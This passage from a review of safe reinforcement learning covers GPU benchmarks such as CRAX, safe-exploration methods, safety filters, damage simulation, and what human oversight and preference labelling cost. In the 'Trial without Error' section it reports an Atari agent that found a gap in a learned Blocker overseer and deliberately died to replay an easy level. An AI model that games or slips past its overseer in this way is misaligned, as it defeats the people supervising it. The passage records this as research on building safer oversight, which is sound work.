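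Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe RL methods with ordinary PPO, with 500 million steps per run and usually ten seeds. They averaged each final policy's results over 128 episodes and called the policy safe if its average cost was below 25.

On identical hardware, Safety-Gymnasium was faster than CRAX with a few environments, but it levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second and ran out of memory beyond 256 environments. CRAX reached about 340,000 steps per second with a humanoid and about a million on two simpler tasks, or 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's peak. The full evaluation on CRAX took two weeks on one H100, which cost about $920 at $2.74 an hour. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that it would take close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

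The one-year estimate assumes that the older benchmark also needs 500 million steps per run. With the 10 million steps that Safety Gym allowed for its simpler robots, the same number of runs would take about a week. Some of CRAX's tasks probably need more than 10 million steps, but much of the gap comes from the larger number of steps per run.

### Which methods were safe

The table shows how the methods did over the 24 combinations of task and difficulty. A win means the highest reward among the safe policies.

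| Method | How it deals with cost | Safe | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Raises a penalty while cost is too high | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Bounds expected cost and restricts each policy update | 83% | 6 |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts the penalty using the size, history and trend of the overshoot | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | Increases a penalty after violations | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |
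| PPO-Cost | Subtracts cost from reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Tells the agent how much of its cost budget remains | 25% | 1 |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 12% | 2 |

The large gap between PPO-Lagrangian and plain PPO shows that the cost limit has an effect on most tasks. PPO's 12% comes from three cases where the limit was loose enough for a policy to satisfy by accident.

Smaller differences in the safety rate are less informative because the rate counts any average cost above the limit of 25 as a failure, however small the overshoot. PPO-PID failed in five cases, but its average cost in each was between 25.2 and 26.5. PPO-Lagrangian failed only once, with a cost of 25.3. PPO, by comparison, reached a cost of 1,153 on the humanoid's easiest speed-limit task.

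An agent can also get full credit on the safety rate by doing nothing. On the hardest spider task, PPO-Lagrangian counted as safe with a reward of 0.0. Leike and colleagues had avoided this problem by including task progress in their hidden score, so an idle agent could score lower than a careless one. CRAX's count of wins partly corrects for the problem, and PPO-Lagrangian is one of the weaker methods by that measure.

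### What the extra speed bought

Tomilin and colleagues say fast simulation can be used for more seeds, wider tuning, tests of individual parts of an algorithm and quicker development. To see how many seeds a reliable comparison needs, they trained every method 20 times on each of the eight easiest tasks and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the final scores. With two seeds, the average interval extended about 90% either side of the mean. With three seeds this fell to 40%, and with five to 22%. Adding more seeds narrowed the interval only slightly.

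Safety Gym's baselines used three seeds. If its tasks vary as much as CRAX's do, many of the differences between its methods are too small to trust. Three seeds can also make results look more certain than they are. On two CRAX tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first few runs happened to give similar results. On the hardest tasks, the interval was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because the agent sometimes failed to learn anything useful.

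The tuning experiments matter as much, because they show that one PPO setting can change which method does best. The clip setting, which limits how far the policy can move in one update, was 0.3 in the main comparison. Lowering it to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O on the easiest block-pushing task from 25–34 to just over 80, with costs still close to the limit. All three then outperformed FOCOPS, which had done best on that task in the main comparison. Without enough computing time to try other settings, the team could easily have credited FOCOPS's safety mechanism with an advantage that came from PPO's settings.

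Fast simulation produced better evidence about safety methods, but most of the extra computation went into longer runs. CRAX uses about 167 times as many steps for each method on each task as Safety Gym used for Point and Car. Its runs are 50 times longer, and it uses about 3.3 times as many seeds.

### Which methods the design favours

Tomilin and colleagues made the tasks they took from Safety-Gymnasium harder, with more hazards and moving targets, because CRAX "lets us train for far more environment steps". As with Craftax, the benchmark's own designers say that fast simulation shaped its tasks. A harder task may test safety better, but it may also put a method that learns from little data at a disadvantage if that method cannot process hundreds of millions of steps in a reasonable time.

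One task, an ant running under a speed limit, stayed close enough to the original for a direct comparison. In a 2-million-step check, PPO-Lagrangian levelled off after about 1 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, with the cost staying around the limit in both. On a task like this, a score taken after 500 million steps would not show whether a method took 1 million steps to learn or 100 million.

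All the methods in the main comparison are on-policy, and most build on PPO. Tomilin and colleagues chose them partly to keep the comparison controlled and partly because they suit a training loop that runs entirely on the GPU. These methods learn from fragments of eight steps. Several compare the average cost per step with the limit divided by the episode length, which avoids the problem that led Lim and Yoo to stagger their resets.

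An appendix compares PPO and SAC, with and without a cost limit, on four of the easiest tasks. SAC with a cost limit stayed within it on all four. It earned much more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on the task with a low ceiling (4,988 against 2,719), but less on two others. Both families trained for 500 million steps, so the comparison doesn't reflect SAC's need for fewer steps.

SAC ran at about a third of PPO's speed. A run with the robot arm took 41 minutes with SAC and 13 with PPO. If every method in the full evaluation were as slow as SAC, the evaluation would take about six weeks instead of two. The extra month is a disadvantage before a deadline, but six weeks is still far less than the year that Tomilin and colleagues estimate for the older benchmark. GPU simulation therefore made off-policy safety research faster than it was before, though it is still slower than on-policy research.

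Tomilin and colleagues left model-based methods for future work, so the approaches Ray and colleagues had considered most promising for reducing accidents during learning are either in CRAX's appendix or missing. But Safety Gym's baselines were also on-policy, long before its tasks had a fast simulator. GPUs therefore cannot be the only reason researchers prefer on-policy methods, though they may make that preference harder to change.

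In another experiment, Tomilin and colleagues first trained a policy using PPO with no cost limit, then used it as the starting point for a safe RL method. This helped the two-legged walker, which otherwise became too cautious, but did not help on most of the other tasks. The approach is reasonable in simulation, where accidents do no damage, but a real robot that learned this way would spend half its training with no incentive to avoid the vases.

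### Violations on the way to a safe policy

The cost of training itself appears in a different appendix, which covers PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID, P3O and FOCOPS on the easiest level. Tomilin and colleagues measured cumulative violation as

$$V = \frac{1}{bT}\int_0^T \max\big(C(t) - b,\; 0\big)\,dt,$$

where $C(t)$ is the cost of an average episode after $t$ steps, $b$ is the limit and $T$ is the length of training. If the cost is 50 for the first fifth of training and stays below the limit of 25 after that, $V$ is 0.2. Unlike the cost rate, $V$ ignores any cost below the limit.

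On the humanoid's speed-limit task, every method in this comparison except FOCOPS exceeded the limit during training, although all four met it by the end. FOCOPS stayed within the limit largely because it barely learned to run: its final reward was 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the limit itself. If each episode lasted its full 2,000 steps, P3O accumulated more than 6 million units of cost above the limit before producing a policy that counts as safe in the main results.

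All four methods also noticeably exceeded the limit while learning to push a block and to circle a point. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent first has to discover which behaviour is unsafe. On the tasks with the low ceiling and the scattered footholds, none of the four ever exceeded the limit, but neither did the final PPO policy, so those tasks provide little evidence about safe exploration.

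P3O shows most clearly how much the choice of metric matters. It had the most wins in the main results and learned fastest on average, but it also had the highest cumulative violation on almost every task where any method broke the limit. PPO-PID and PPO-Lagrangian learned at similar speeds, but PPO-PID accumulated less violation during training. A laboratory that plans to train entirely in simulation could sensibly choose P3O. For a robot that has to learn around real breakable objects, the ranking in the appendix is more useful, although a perfect score of zero still permits a cost of 25 in every episode, or about 6 million units over 500 million steps on the humanoid task.

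The measurements are also coarse for this purpose. Tomilin and colleagues logged costs once every million steps. A real robot acting 20 times a second would take about 14 hours to complete that many, so its first day would produce only one or two data points.

Fast simulation makes it practical to draw such curves over many seeds and settings, but recording harm during training was practical well before CRAX. Ray and colleagues published cost curves for all 18 of their environments in 2019, using ordinary CPU simulation. Including this harm in the main ranking would take no extra computation.

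## Methods that must stay safe while they learn

Two training methods can produce equally safe policies but do very different amounts of harm during training. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) compares its method, CAP, with three on-policy methods on the simulated two-legged cheetah, which had to run without going too fast. The last column of the table shows how many 1,000-step training episodes went over the cost limit.

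| Method | Training steps | Final reward | Final cost (limit 152) | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,000,000 | 2,791 | 297 | 378 |
| FOCOPS | 1,000,000 | 1,591 | 160 | 203 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,437 | 151 | 108 |
| CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |

PPO-Lagrangian and CAP finished with nearly the same reward, and both were within the limit. But PPO-Lagrangian had about 64 times as many unsafe episodes, because it needed ten times as much training and each of its episodes was about six times as likely to be unsafe. If every step happens in the real world, a method that needs fewer steps has fewer chances to do harm.

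PPO-Lagrangian had no unsafe episodes in its first 100,000 steps either, because it had not yet learned to run fast enough to break the limit. CAP did much worse on a second task, a racing game in which any skid broke the rules, and skidded in 93 of its 200 training episodes. CAP begins with random actions, which are harmless when a cheetah cannot run yet but can make a car skid. A method that has to be safe from the first episode needs some knowledge in advance.

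### Planning with an uncertain model

CAP is a model-based method that allows for errors in its own predictions. It repeats four steps:

1. Train several neural networks on all the data so far to predict what each action will lead to.
2. Search for actions with a high predicted reward and a predicted cost within the limit, adding a penalty to the cost wherever the networks are uncertain.
3. Carry out those actions in the environment for one episode and record the actual cost.
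4. Raise the penalty if the cost was over the limit, and lower it if the cost was under.

In step 2, an action with predicted cost $c$ counts as costing $c + \kappa u$, where $u$ is the uncertainty of the prediction and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the robot among the vases has often driven on carpet but never on tiles, $u$ is higher on the tiles, and the robot keeps away from them unless it is well within its limit. Step 4 updates the penalty by

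$$\kappa_{\text{new}} = \kappa + \alpha\,(C - b),$$

where $C$ is the episode's actual cost, $b$ the limit and $\alpha$ the size of the adjustment.

Ma and colleagues proved that, in small environments with a finite number of situations, a large enough penalty keeps every policy within the limit during training, with high probability. In practice that penalty can be so large that no plan is acceptable, so CAP adjusts it. With an adjustable penalty, CAP had no violations in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, while versions with a fixed penalty had some. But CAP raises the penalty only after an episode has gone over the limit, so on harder tasks it still learns partly from violations.

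*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the penalty with a stricter test. Its method, SBSRL, keeps several plausible versions of the physics and accepts a policy only if the policy's expected cost is within the limit in all of them.

Suppose the robot might be on a slippery floor. Five models predict damage scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 18 for a fast route past the vases, and the safety limit is 10. The average is 6, so a planner that used the average would take the fast route. SBSRL rejects it because one model's prediction is over the limit. If a few slower crossings then show that the floor is not slippery, the robot can take the fast route. In simulated tests with a pendulum and a pole on a cart, planning with the average exceeded the safety limit on both tasks.

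A planner this cautious might never try anything new, so SBSRL also requires each policy to visit enough situations where the method's predictions are uncertain. If the safe policy with the highest expected reward already does this, the requirement doesn't affect the choice. Once no safe policy can meet the requirement, exploration ends and the method picks the safe policy with the highest expected reward.

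Vignola and colleagues proved that SBSRL stays within the limit with high probability when it models the physics with Gaussian processes, which give an error estimate with every prediction. The proof needs at least one of the sampled versions to be close to the truth. If each sample has probability $p$ of being close, the chance that at least one of $M$ samples is close is

$$1 - (1-p)^M.$$

This can require many samples. If seven numbers describe a car's state and a sample has a one-in-two chance of being close on each, then the chance $p$ that it is close on all seven is less than 1%, and it takes 382 samples to be 95% sure that at least one is. For robots, Vignola and colleagues used five neural networks instead of random samples. Networks trained on relevant data should do better, but the proof does not cover them.

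The team tested this version on a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to drive around tyres to a goal. The safety limit applied to the kinetic energy lost in collisions and allowed light contact. The team first collected 25,000 real steps, about seven minutes of driving, with a safe but mediocre policy and trained the networks on them. The car then learned over 75 real episodes in each of three runs. The average energy lost in collisions stayed within the limit throughout, and the car's reward improved. A version that used only the average prediction lost more energy in collisions.

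Three runs of 75 episodes give little evidence about rare accidents. Even if none of the 225 episodes included a serious crash, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 75 episodes, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Replacing dangerous actions

A safety filter checks every action a policy proposes and replaces dangerous ones before the robot carries them out. Researchers can then train the policy with an ordinary RL algorithm.

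The filter has to look further ahead than the next step. Suppose a robot is moving towards a vase at one metre per second and can slow by at most one metre per second each second, so it needs half a metre to stop. If the vase is 40 centimetres away and there is no room to steer around it, no action can prevent a collision. The safe set contains only situations from which the robot can avoid harm indefinitely. A perfect filter allows every action that is certain to keep the robot in the safe set and replaces all others.

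Researchers have often assumed that filters limit how well a policy can perform. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that a perfect filter does not. The main step in the proof is

$$\max_{a}\big[\,r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\,\big] \;=\; \max_{a\ \text{safe}}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\,\big].$$

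Here $\phi(s,a)$ is the action the filter outputs when the policy proposes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s')$ is the value of the next situation. The policy can propose any action on the left side of the equation but only safe actions on the right. The two sides are equal because the filter replaces every unsafe proposal with a safe action and leaves safe ones unchanged, so the robot can do the same things in both cases. The best policy trained with the filter therefore gets as much reward as the best policy that never causes harm.

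The theorem requires the probability of failure to be zero, which is stricter than a CMDP's limit on average cost. It also assumes that a perfect filter exists, every episode starts in the safe set, and the physics never changes. It covers only the final result, not how quickly a policy learns.

Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated two-wheeled car. One simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a cautious fallback policy, and allows the action if the simulated car stops safely. With this filter, the car had no violations in five runs on each of two tasks: driving to a goal among pillars (100,000 steps) and circling inside walls (150,000 steps). It earned at least as much reward as SAC without a filter, and it learned the circling task faster, probably because it spent less time on attempts that ended at a wall.

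The count of zero excludes the fallback policy's earlier training, which took 2 million steps in the simulator, 13 to 20 times as many as either task, and presumably involved many collisions. The filter also needs accurate predictions of the next 100 steps. These are easy to get when the car is simulated, but on a real robot they would contain errors.

The other filter uses a neural network to estimate whether a situation is safe, without simulating what comes next. It allowed some violations, though fewer than training without a filter. Oh and colleagues chose its safety threshold by trying several values and comparing the resulting rewards and violations. Testing a bad threshold on a real robot could have caused accidents.

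Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed learning the filter and the policy at the same time. Their filter relies on a barrier function, which gives every situation a number that is low at the start and high wherever the robot is unsafe. Suppose the number is at most $\eta$ at the start, at least $\nu$ in every unsafe situation, and rises by no more than $c$ per step on average. The chance of reaching an unsafe situation within $T$ steps is then at most

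$$\frac{\eta + cT}{\nu}.$$

With $\eta = 1$, $\nu = 100$ and $c = 0.04$, the bound is 5% over 100 steps but 41% over 1,000. The method learns its barrier from the robot's own exploration, so it needs less preparation than Oh and colleagues' filters. But the barrier is least reliable at the beginning, when the robot has collected little data.

### Starting from a conservative policy

A third approach starts the robot with a slow, safe policy and lets it learn a better one. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, SOOPER, which combines the safe policy with a learned model. Before each action, SOOPER selects which policy controls the robot.

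SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the conservative policy. If the total is below the limit, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the conservative policy takes over. Suppose the limit is 10 and there is no discounting. If the cost so far is 4 and the estimate is 3, the robot can continue with the new policy. If the cost so far is 6 and the estimate is 5, it must switch to the conservative one.

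The estimate is pessimistic because SOOPER adds a penalty wherever its models' predictions differ, much as CAP does. More data reduces these differences, so the robot can follow the new policy for longer before it has to switch.

Between real episodes, the new policy practises in the learned model, where mistakes do no damage. A practice episode ends whenever the rule would switch to the conservative policy, and the new policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the conservative policy would have earned from that point. It therefore learns to avoid the switch when a better safe route exists. A bonus for uncertain situations encourages it to explore. On two tasks that Wendl and colleagues examined, the new policy kept incurring high safety costs when practice episodes did not end early.

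SOOPER provably stays within the safety limit in every episode with high probability, and its average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks towards zero as training continues. Both guarantees require a starting policy that is safe under every plausible version of the physics, and a model whose error estimates are right.

For their simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the starting policy on many random variations of the physics. They increased the cost wherever the variations led to different outcomes, which kept the policy away from situations where an error in the simulator could matter. For tests on a real race car like the one in the SBSRL experiment, the starting policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward and kept the average cost within the limit throughout training, over five runs. In a second test, the starting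 policy was learned from 25,000 real steps, though the team had collected them using the policy from the simulator. SOOPER again improved on the starting policy within the limit.

The starting policy also reduced the learning needed. In a simulated navigation task, robots that learned from scratch failed to master the task in 200 episodes, even with a safe backup. A robot that began with the trained policy but used simple braking as its backup stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

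The table summarises what the main methods needed before they started and what happened while they learned.

| Method and test | Needed in advance | Learning on the task | Harm while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAP, simulated cheetah | Data from random actions | 100,000 simulated steps | 1.7 unsafe episodes |
| SBSRL, real race car | 25,000 real steps from a safe policy | 75 real episodes per run | Average cost within limit |
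| Look-ahead filter, simulated car | Fallback policy trained for 2 million simulated steps; a way to predict the next 100 steps | 100,000 or 150,000 simulated steps | No violations |
| SOOPER, real race car | Safe policy from a simulator or from 25,000 real steps | Real episodes, five runs | Average cost within limit |

### When crashes cost nothing

Avoiding a simulated crash earns a researcher little credit, because the crash breaks nothing. A benchmark that scored only finished policies would rate CAP and PPO-Lagrangian about equally on the cheetah task. CAP needs a tenth as many steps, but that would hardly matter, since a million steps take less than a minute at the speeds Zakka and colleagues measured on one GPU. Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX add to the incentive to ignore harm during training by leaving it out of their main results.

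Researchers can often ignore safety during learning without causing harm. If a robot does all its learning in a simulator, careful exploration uses extra computation without preventing any real damage. Simulated exploration, one of the approaches Amodei and colleagues listed in 2016, is then enough, provided that the robot stops learning before it operates in the real world.

Fast simulation also provides much of what these methods need. SOOPER's starting policy on the race car came from a simulator, as did the fallback policy in Oh and colleagues' filter. The fallback policy took 2 million steps to train. A real robot taking 20 steps a second would need about 28 hours to complete that many, and it might break before finishing. Parallel simulators also suit training on random variations of the physics, because they can give each of thousands of simulated robots a different floor or motor.

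Researchers can also test a method in a simulator to find out where it fails without damaging anything. Vignola and colleagues trained SBSRL 25 times on each of five simulated tasks, and each experiment took less than an hour and a half on gaming GPUs. They trained it three times on the real car.

None of these papers measured whether cheap simulation draws researchers away from safe exploration, so that part of the claim is plausible but untested. Work on safe exploration has continued. Filters, policy priors and SBSRL all appeared between October 2025 and May 2026, although the last two came from overlapping teams at ETH Zurich. Cheap simulation may instead have influenced which kinds of safe exploration are practical, because better simulators lower the cost of methods that start from a simulated policy much more than the cost of methods that have to begin on a real robot.

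### Where simulation stops being a substitute

Simulated practice can replace real exploration only if the simulator is close enough to reality. The race car's first policy was safe on the real car but earned only about half the reward that SOOPER eventually reached. A larger gap between simulator and reality requires a more cautious starting policy, which may leave more to learn on the real machine.

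Further learning can undo the safety of the original policy. Wendl and colleagues trained safe policies for five simulated tasks, then changed the physics, for example by altering the length of a pole or the strength of a motor. They continued training with SOOPER and other methods, including two that engineers commonly use to adapt a policy under a safety limit. Only SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks. A policy that is safe at the end of simulation may therefore need a safe learning method as soon as it starts to adapt.

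Robots may also have to keep learning long after deployment, because wheels wear down and the owner of the room may buy a taller vase. Current methods for safe exploration are not fully ready for this either. SOOPER and SBSRL learn in separate episodes, so someone or something has to return the car to its starting position each time. Both teams call learning without such resets an open problem. Oh and colleagues' filter has to be rebuilt if the physics or the definition of failure changes.

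Some harms are missing from simulators. Most robot simulators can calculate the force of a collision but do not record that it would have cracked an egg. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with a benchmark of 32 household tasks and a software add-on that estimates damage from forces, heat and liquids. The robot and every object start with a health score of 100, which falls as they take damage.

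For collisions and squeezing, the loss of health at each time step is

$$\Lambda\,\max(\alpha F_1 + \beta F_2 - E,\; 0).$$

$F_1$ is the total contact force along the direction in which the object is accelerating, as in a knock, and $F_2$ is the rest, as in a squeeze. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how much each kind of force matters, $E$ is the load that the object can take without damage, and $\Lambda$ sets how fast it loses health above that load. If an egg can take a load of 10 and $\Lambda$ is 2, it loses 6 points of health at every step under a load of 13.

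Balaji and colleagues used the benchmark to test GR00T, an NVIDIA model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. It opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts, but did so without causing damage in only 4%. It lit a fire in 60% of attempts, and caused damage every time. A conventional benchmark would have counted every completed attempt as a success, even when it caused damage.

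The damage signal also helps with training. Balaji and colleagues used PPO to teach a robot to place a plate, first with a reward for the task alone and then with damage subtracted from the reward. Safe successes rose from almost zero to over 80% of attempts. This is the fixed-penalty approach that Ray and colleagues had criticised, so a designer still has to decide how heavily to penalise damage relative to completing the task.

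A test on a real robot arm shows that what a simulator leaves out can matter. Balaji and colleagues trained two sets of policies to imitate demonstrations that people recorded in the simulator, in which they shelved a cereal box and poured water. One set learned from demonstrations that people recorded without seeing damage scores. For the other, the team removed every demonstration in which an object's health fell below 95. The table shows the results of 20 real attempts with each set.

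| Training data | Completed the task | Completed it safely | Behaved unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded without damage scores | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Damaging demonstrations removed | 15 | 13 | 3 |

The unsafe behaviour included knocking over fragile objects and spilling water on a laptop. The experiment was small and used imitation instead of trial and error, but the difference is large. The experiment also shows that a simulator can prevent more real harm once someone makes it simulate the damage it had left out.

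To add that damage, someone has to set the limits for each object, and the formulas only approximate how things break, burn or short-circuit. One of the two simulators that Balaji and colleagues used could not represent heat or liquids, so it could not simulate a scorched toy or a wet laptop. Safe exploration has a similar weakness, because SOOPER and SBSRL can limit only the harms that their designers chose to measure. On the race car, SBSRL's measure of harm was the energy of collisions with tyres, so a manoeuvre that slowly wrecked the motor would have counted as safe.

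## Methods that need human time

A person watching a robot can object to harm that its designers didn't think to measure, such as a scratch in the floor, but a faster simulator doesn't help that person judge faster.

A CRAX run has 500 million steps. If a person reviewed 1% of them and spent one second on each, they would make 5 million judgements in about 1,400 hours, or 35 full-time weeks. The table compares this with the time needed to produce the steps.

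| Steps per second | Producing the steps | Human review | Review as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (real robot) | 6,900 hours | 1,400 hours | 17% |
| 20,000 | 6.9 hours | 1,400 hours | 99.5% |
| 620,000 | 13 minutes | 1,400 hours | 99.98% |

The review adds a fifth to the time needed on the real robot. With the fast simulator, it takes up nearly all of the time, and an infinitely fast simulator would save only another 13 minutes. A laboratory could hire 100 reviewers and finish the review in 14 hours, but it would still pay for 1,400 hours of work. At the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that costs about $10,000, compared with 61 cents for the simulation.

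The example assumes that the more steps the agent takes, the more steps a person has to judge. Researchers have tried to avoid this by collecting a limited number of human judgements and training a program to supply the rest.

### Blocking dangerous actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether an agent could learn without a single catastrophe if a person stopped it in time. They used three Atari games. Since nobody minds if an agent dies in a game, they picked events to treat as catastrophes: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Training had three stages:

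1. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game, replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one, and gave the agent a penalty for proposing it.
2. A neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate the person's decisions. The team set it to block an action even when it was only slightly suspicious.
3. The Blocker replaced the person, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

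Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and in Road Runner deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker had failed badly. The agent could collect more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level. After 16 million frames, it found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it. A person would have recognised the danger there, but the Blocker did not. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. An agent that trains for longer has more chances to find such gaps, so cheap simulation can make a learned overseer less reliable.

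Agents that lost points for causing catastrophes, but were not blocked from doing so, never stopped completely. In Pong, the agent seemed to forget how bad the forbidden zone was after avoiding it for a while. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place after training.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where $t$ is the time a person spends on each observation, $N$ is the number of catastrophic actions the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations it takes to find one. In Pong, $t$ was 0.8 seconds, $\rho$ was 166 and $N$ was 120, which gives a little over four hours.

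The value of $\rho$ was low because a new agent constantly makes mistakes. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the team had started with an agent that careful, someone would have had to watch it continuously for 110 days to collect 120 examples. A more sample-efficient agent can need more human time because it makes fewer of the mistakes that the Blocker has to learn from.

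Saunders and colleagues estimated that an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and that a person would need at least a year to watch them all. At 0.8 seconds per frame, watching them would take two and a half years.

Simulation could still reduce the human work. Saunders and colleagues suggest training an agent in simulation to seek out catastrophes, which would lower $\rho$. Researchers can also reuse a Blocker. The Pong Blocker stopped every catastrophe by several other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. A team could therefore test many algorithms without new human oversight for each one.

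### Learning from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used people as judges instead of guards. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the rewards it predicts. The method assumes that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

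$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total rewards the model predicts for the clips. If it predicts 2 for a clip in which the robot steers around a vase and 1 for a clip in which it brushes against one, it expects a person to choose the first clip 73% of the time. If people choose it more often than that, training widens the gap.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports experiments that used 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. A comparison usually took three to five seconds, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour.

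Christiano and colleagues also trained agents with synthetic feedback, in which a program always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on the four-legged ant, where they were better. The instructions had told people to prefer an ant that stood upright, which proved useful guidance. In most Atari games, human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse. The agent trained on human labels never beat the first level of Qbert. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than one trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each human result came from a single run, so some of these differences may be chance.

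A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), found that human feedback performed about as well as synthetic feedback in most games, better in one and clearly worse in three. It did worse partly because people tried to help by rewarding intermediate steps, and the reward model learned the wrong thing from this.

A reward model needs new human judgements as the agent's behaviour changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. A person therefore has to keep labelling during training. At four seconds each, 700 comparisons take 47 minutes, so labelling delays a simulation that could finish in 13 minutes.

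For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues put the computing cost at about $25 and the labour cost at about $36. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost about as much as labour. That reasoning depends on 2017 prices. If the computing cost fell to 61 cents, labour would make up 98% of the total.

### Simulated teachers

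Labelling becomes a much bigger obstacle when researchers compare several methods. The 800-run comparison estimated earlier takes seven and a half days on one GPU. If each run also needed 700 human comparisons at four seconds each, people would spend about 620 hours labelling.

Researchers therefore often use a simulated teacher, a program that compares clips using a known reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built the *B-Pref* benchmark around such teachers. They described real human input as ideal but "prohibitive" because it makes evaluating new methods too slow. This is direct evidence that the time human feedback takes affects how researchers test these methods. It does not show that GPU simulation caused the problem, since Christiano and colleagues were already using synthetic feedback in 2017.

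A teacher that always prefers the higher reward is unrealistic, so Lee and colleagues added five kinds of human behaviour, one at a time:

- Uncertainty: the teacher chooses at random, with probabilities like those in the formula above, so it makes more errors when two clips are close.
- Mistakes: it gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- Short memory: it gives more weight to the end of a clip. A vase broken 25 steps before the end counts only 7% as much as one broken at the last step.
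- Skipping: it refuses to compare two clips if both are poor.
- Ties: it calls two clips equal if their rewards are similar.

The researchers tested two methods, one based on PPO and one on SAC. The SAC version did better in most environments, but both often did poorly when the teacher could give wrong answers. Letting the teacher skip questions or declare ties did little harm, and on a hard walking task it was even more useful than perfect answers. Researchers still use these errors to imitate people. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) applied them to its simulated users, changing 16% of the labels in one setting and 28% in another.

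Results with real people are not always very different from results with simulated feedback. In *MENTOR* (2024), human and synthetic labels disagreed 10% to 20% of the time, but agents learned at similar rates from both. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveyed 45 preference-learning studies and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the authors. In its own study of 16 participants, its method did about as well with people as with a simulated teacher on a pole-balancing task. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also found only a small gap in a study where eight participants rated single clips.

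*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one method on seven datasets and reported an average score of 78.6 with a simulated teacher and 75.5 with people. The average hides a larger difference on one of the walking datasets, where the score was 108.1 with the simulated teacher and 90.8 with people.

Whether the teacher is a person or a simulation can also affect which method looks best. *Preference Transformer* (2023) presents a reward model that takes into account what happened earlier in a clip. The model did well with both kinds of teacher, while two older reward models did worse with people on some of the easier tasks. In one maze example, a person could see that the agent was heading in the right direction, but the simulated teacher missed this because it only added up rewards. The paper warns that tests with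 simulated teachers "can generate misleading information", though its own authors provided the human labels.

Simulated scores can also be too low. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one method did much worse with a simulated teacher than with people, so researchers cannot correct simulated scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

People may also want something other than the programmed reward. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips, each with its true reward shown above it. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower reward, because the other looked clumsy or indirect. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's preferences also depend on what they believe the agent is capable of.

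The limits of simulated teachers matter especially for safety. If the reward function leaves out scratches in the floor, a simulated teacher that answers from it will never mark them as bad, however many realistic errors it makes. Researchers can use it to test whether a method copes with unreliable answers, but not whether asking people reveals harms that the designers missed.

### Simulating a person who steps in

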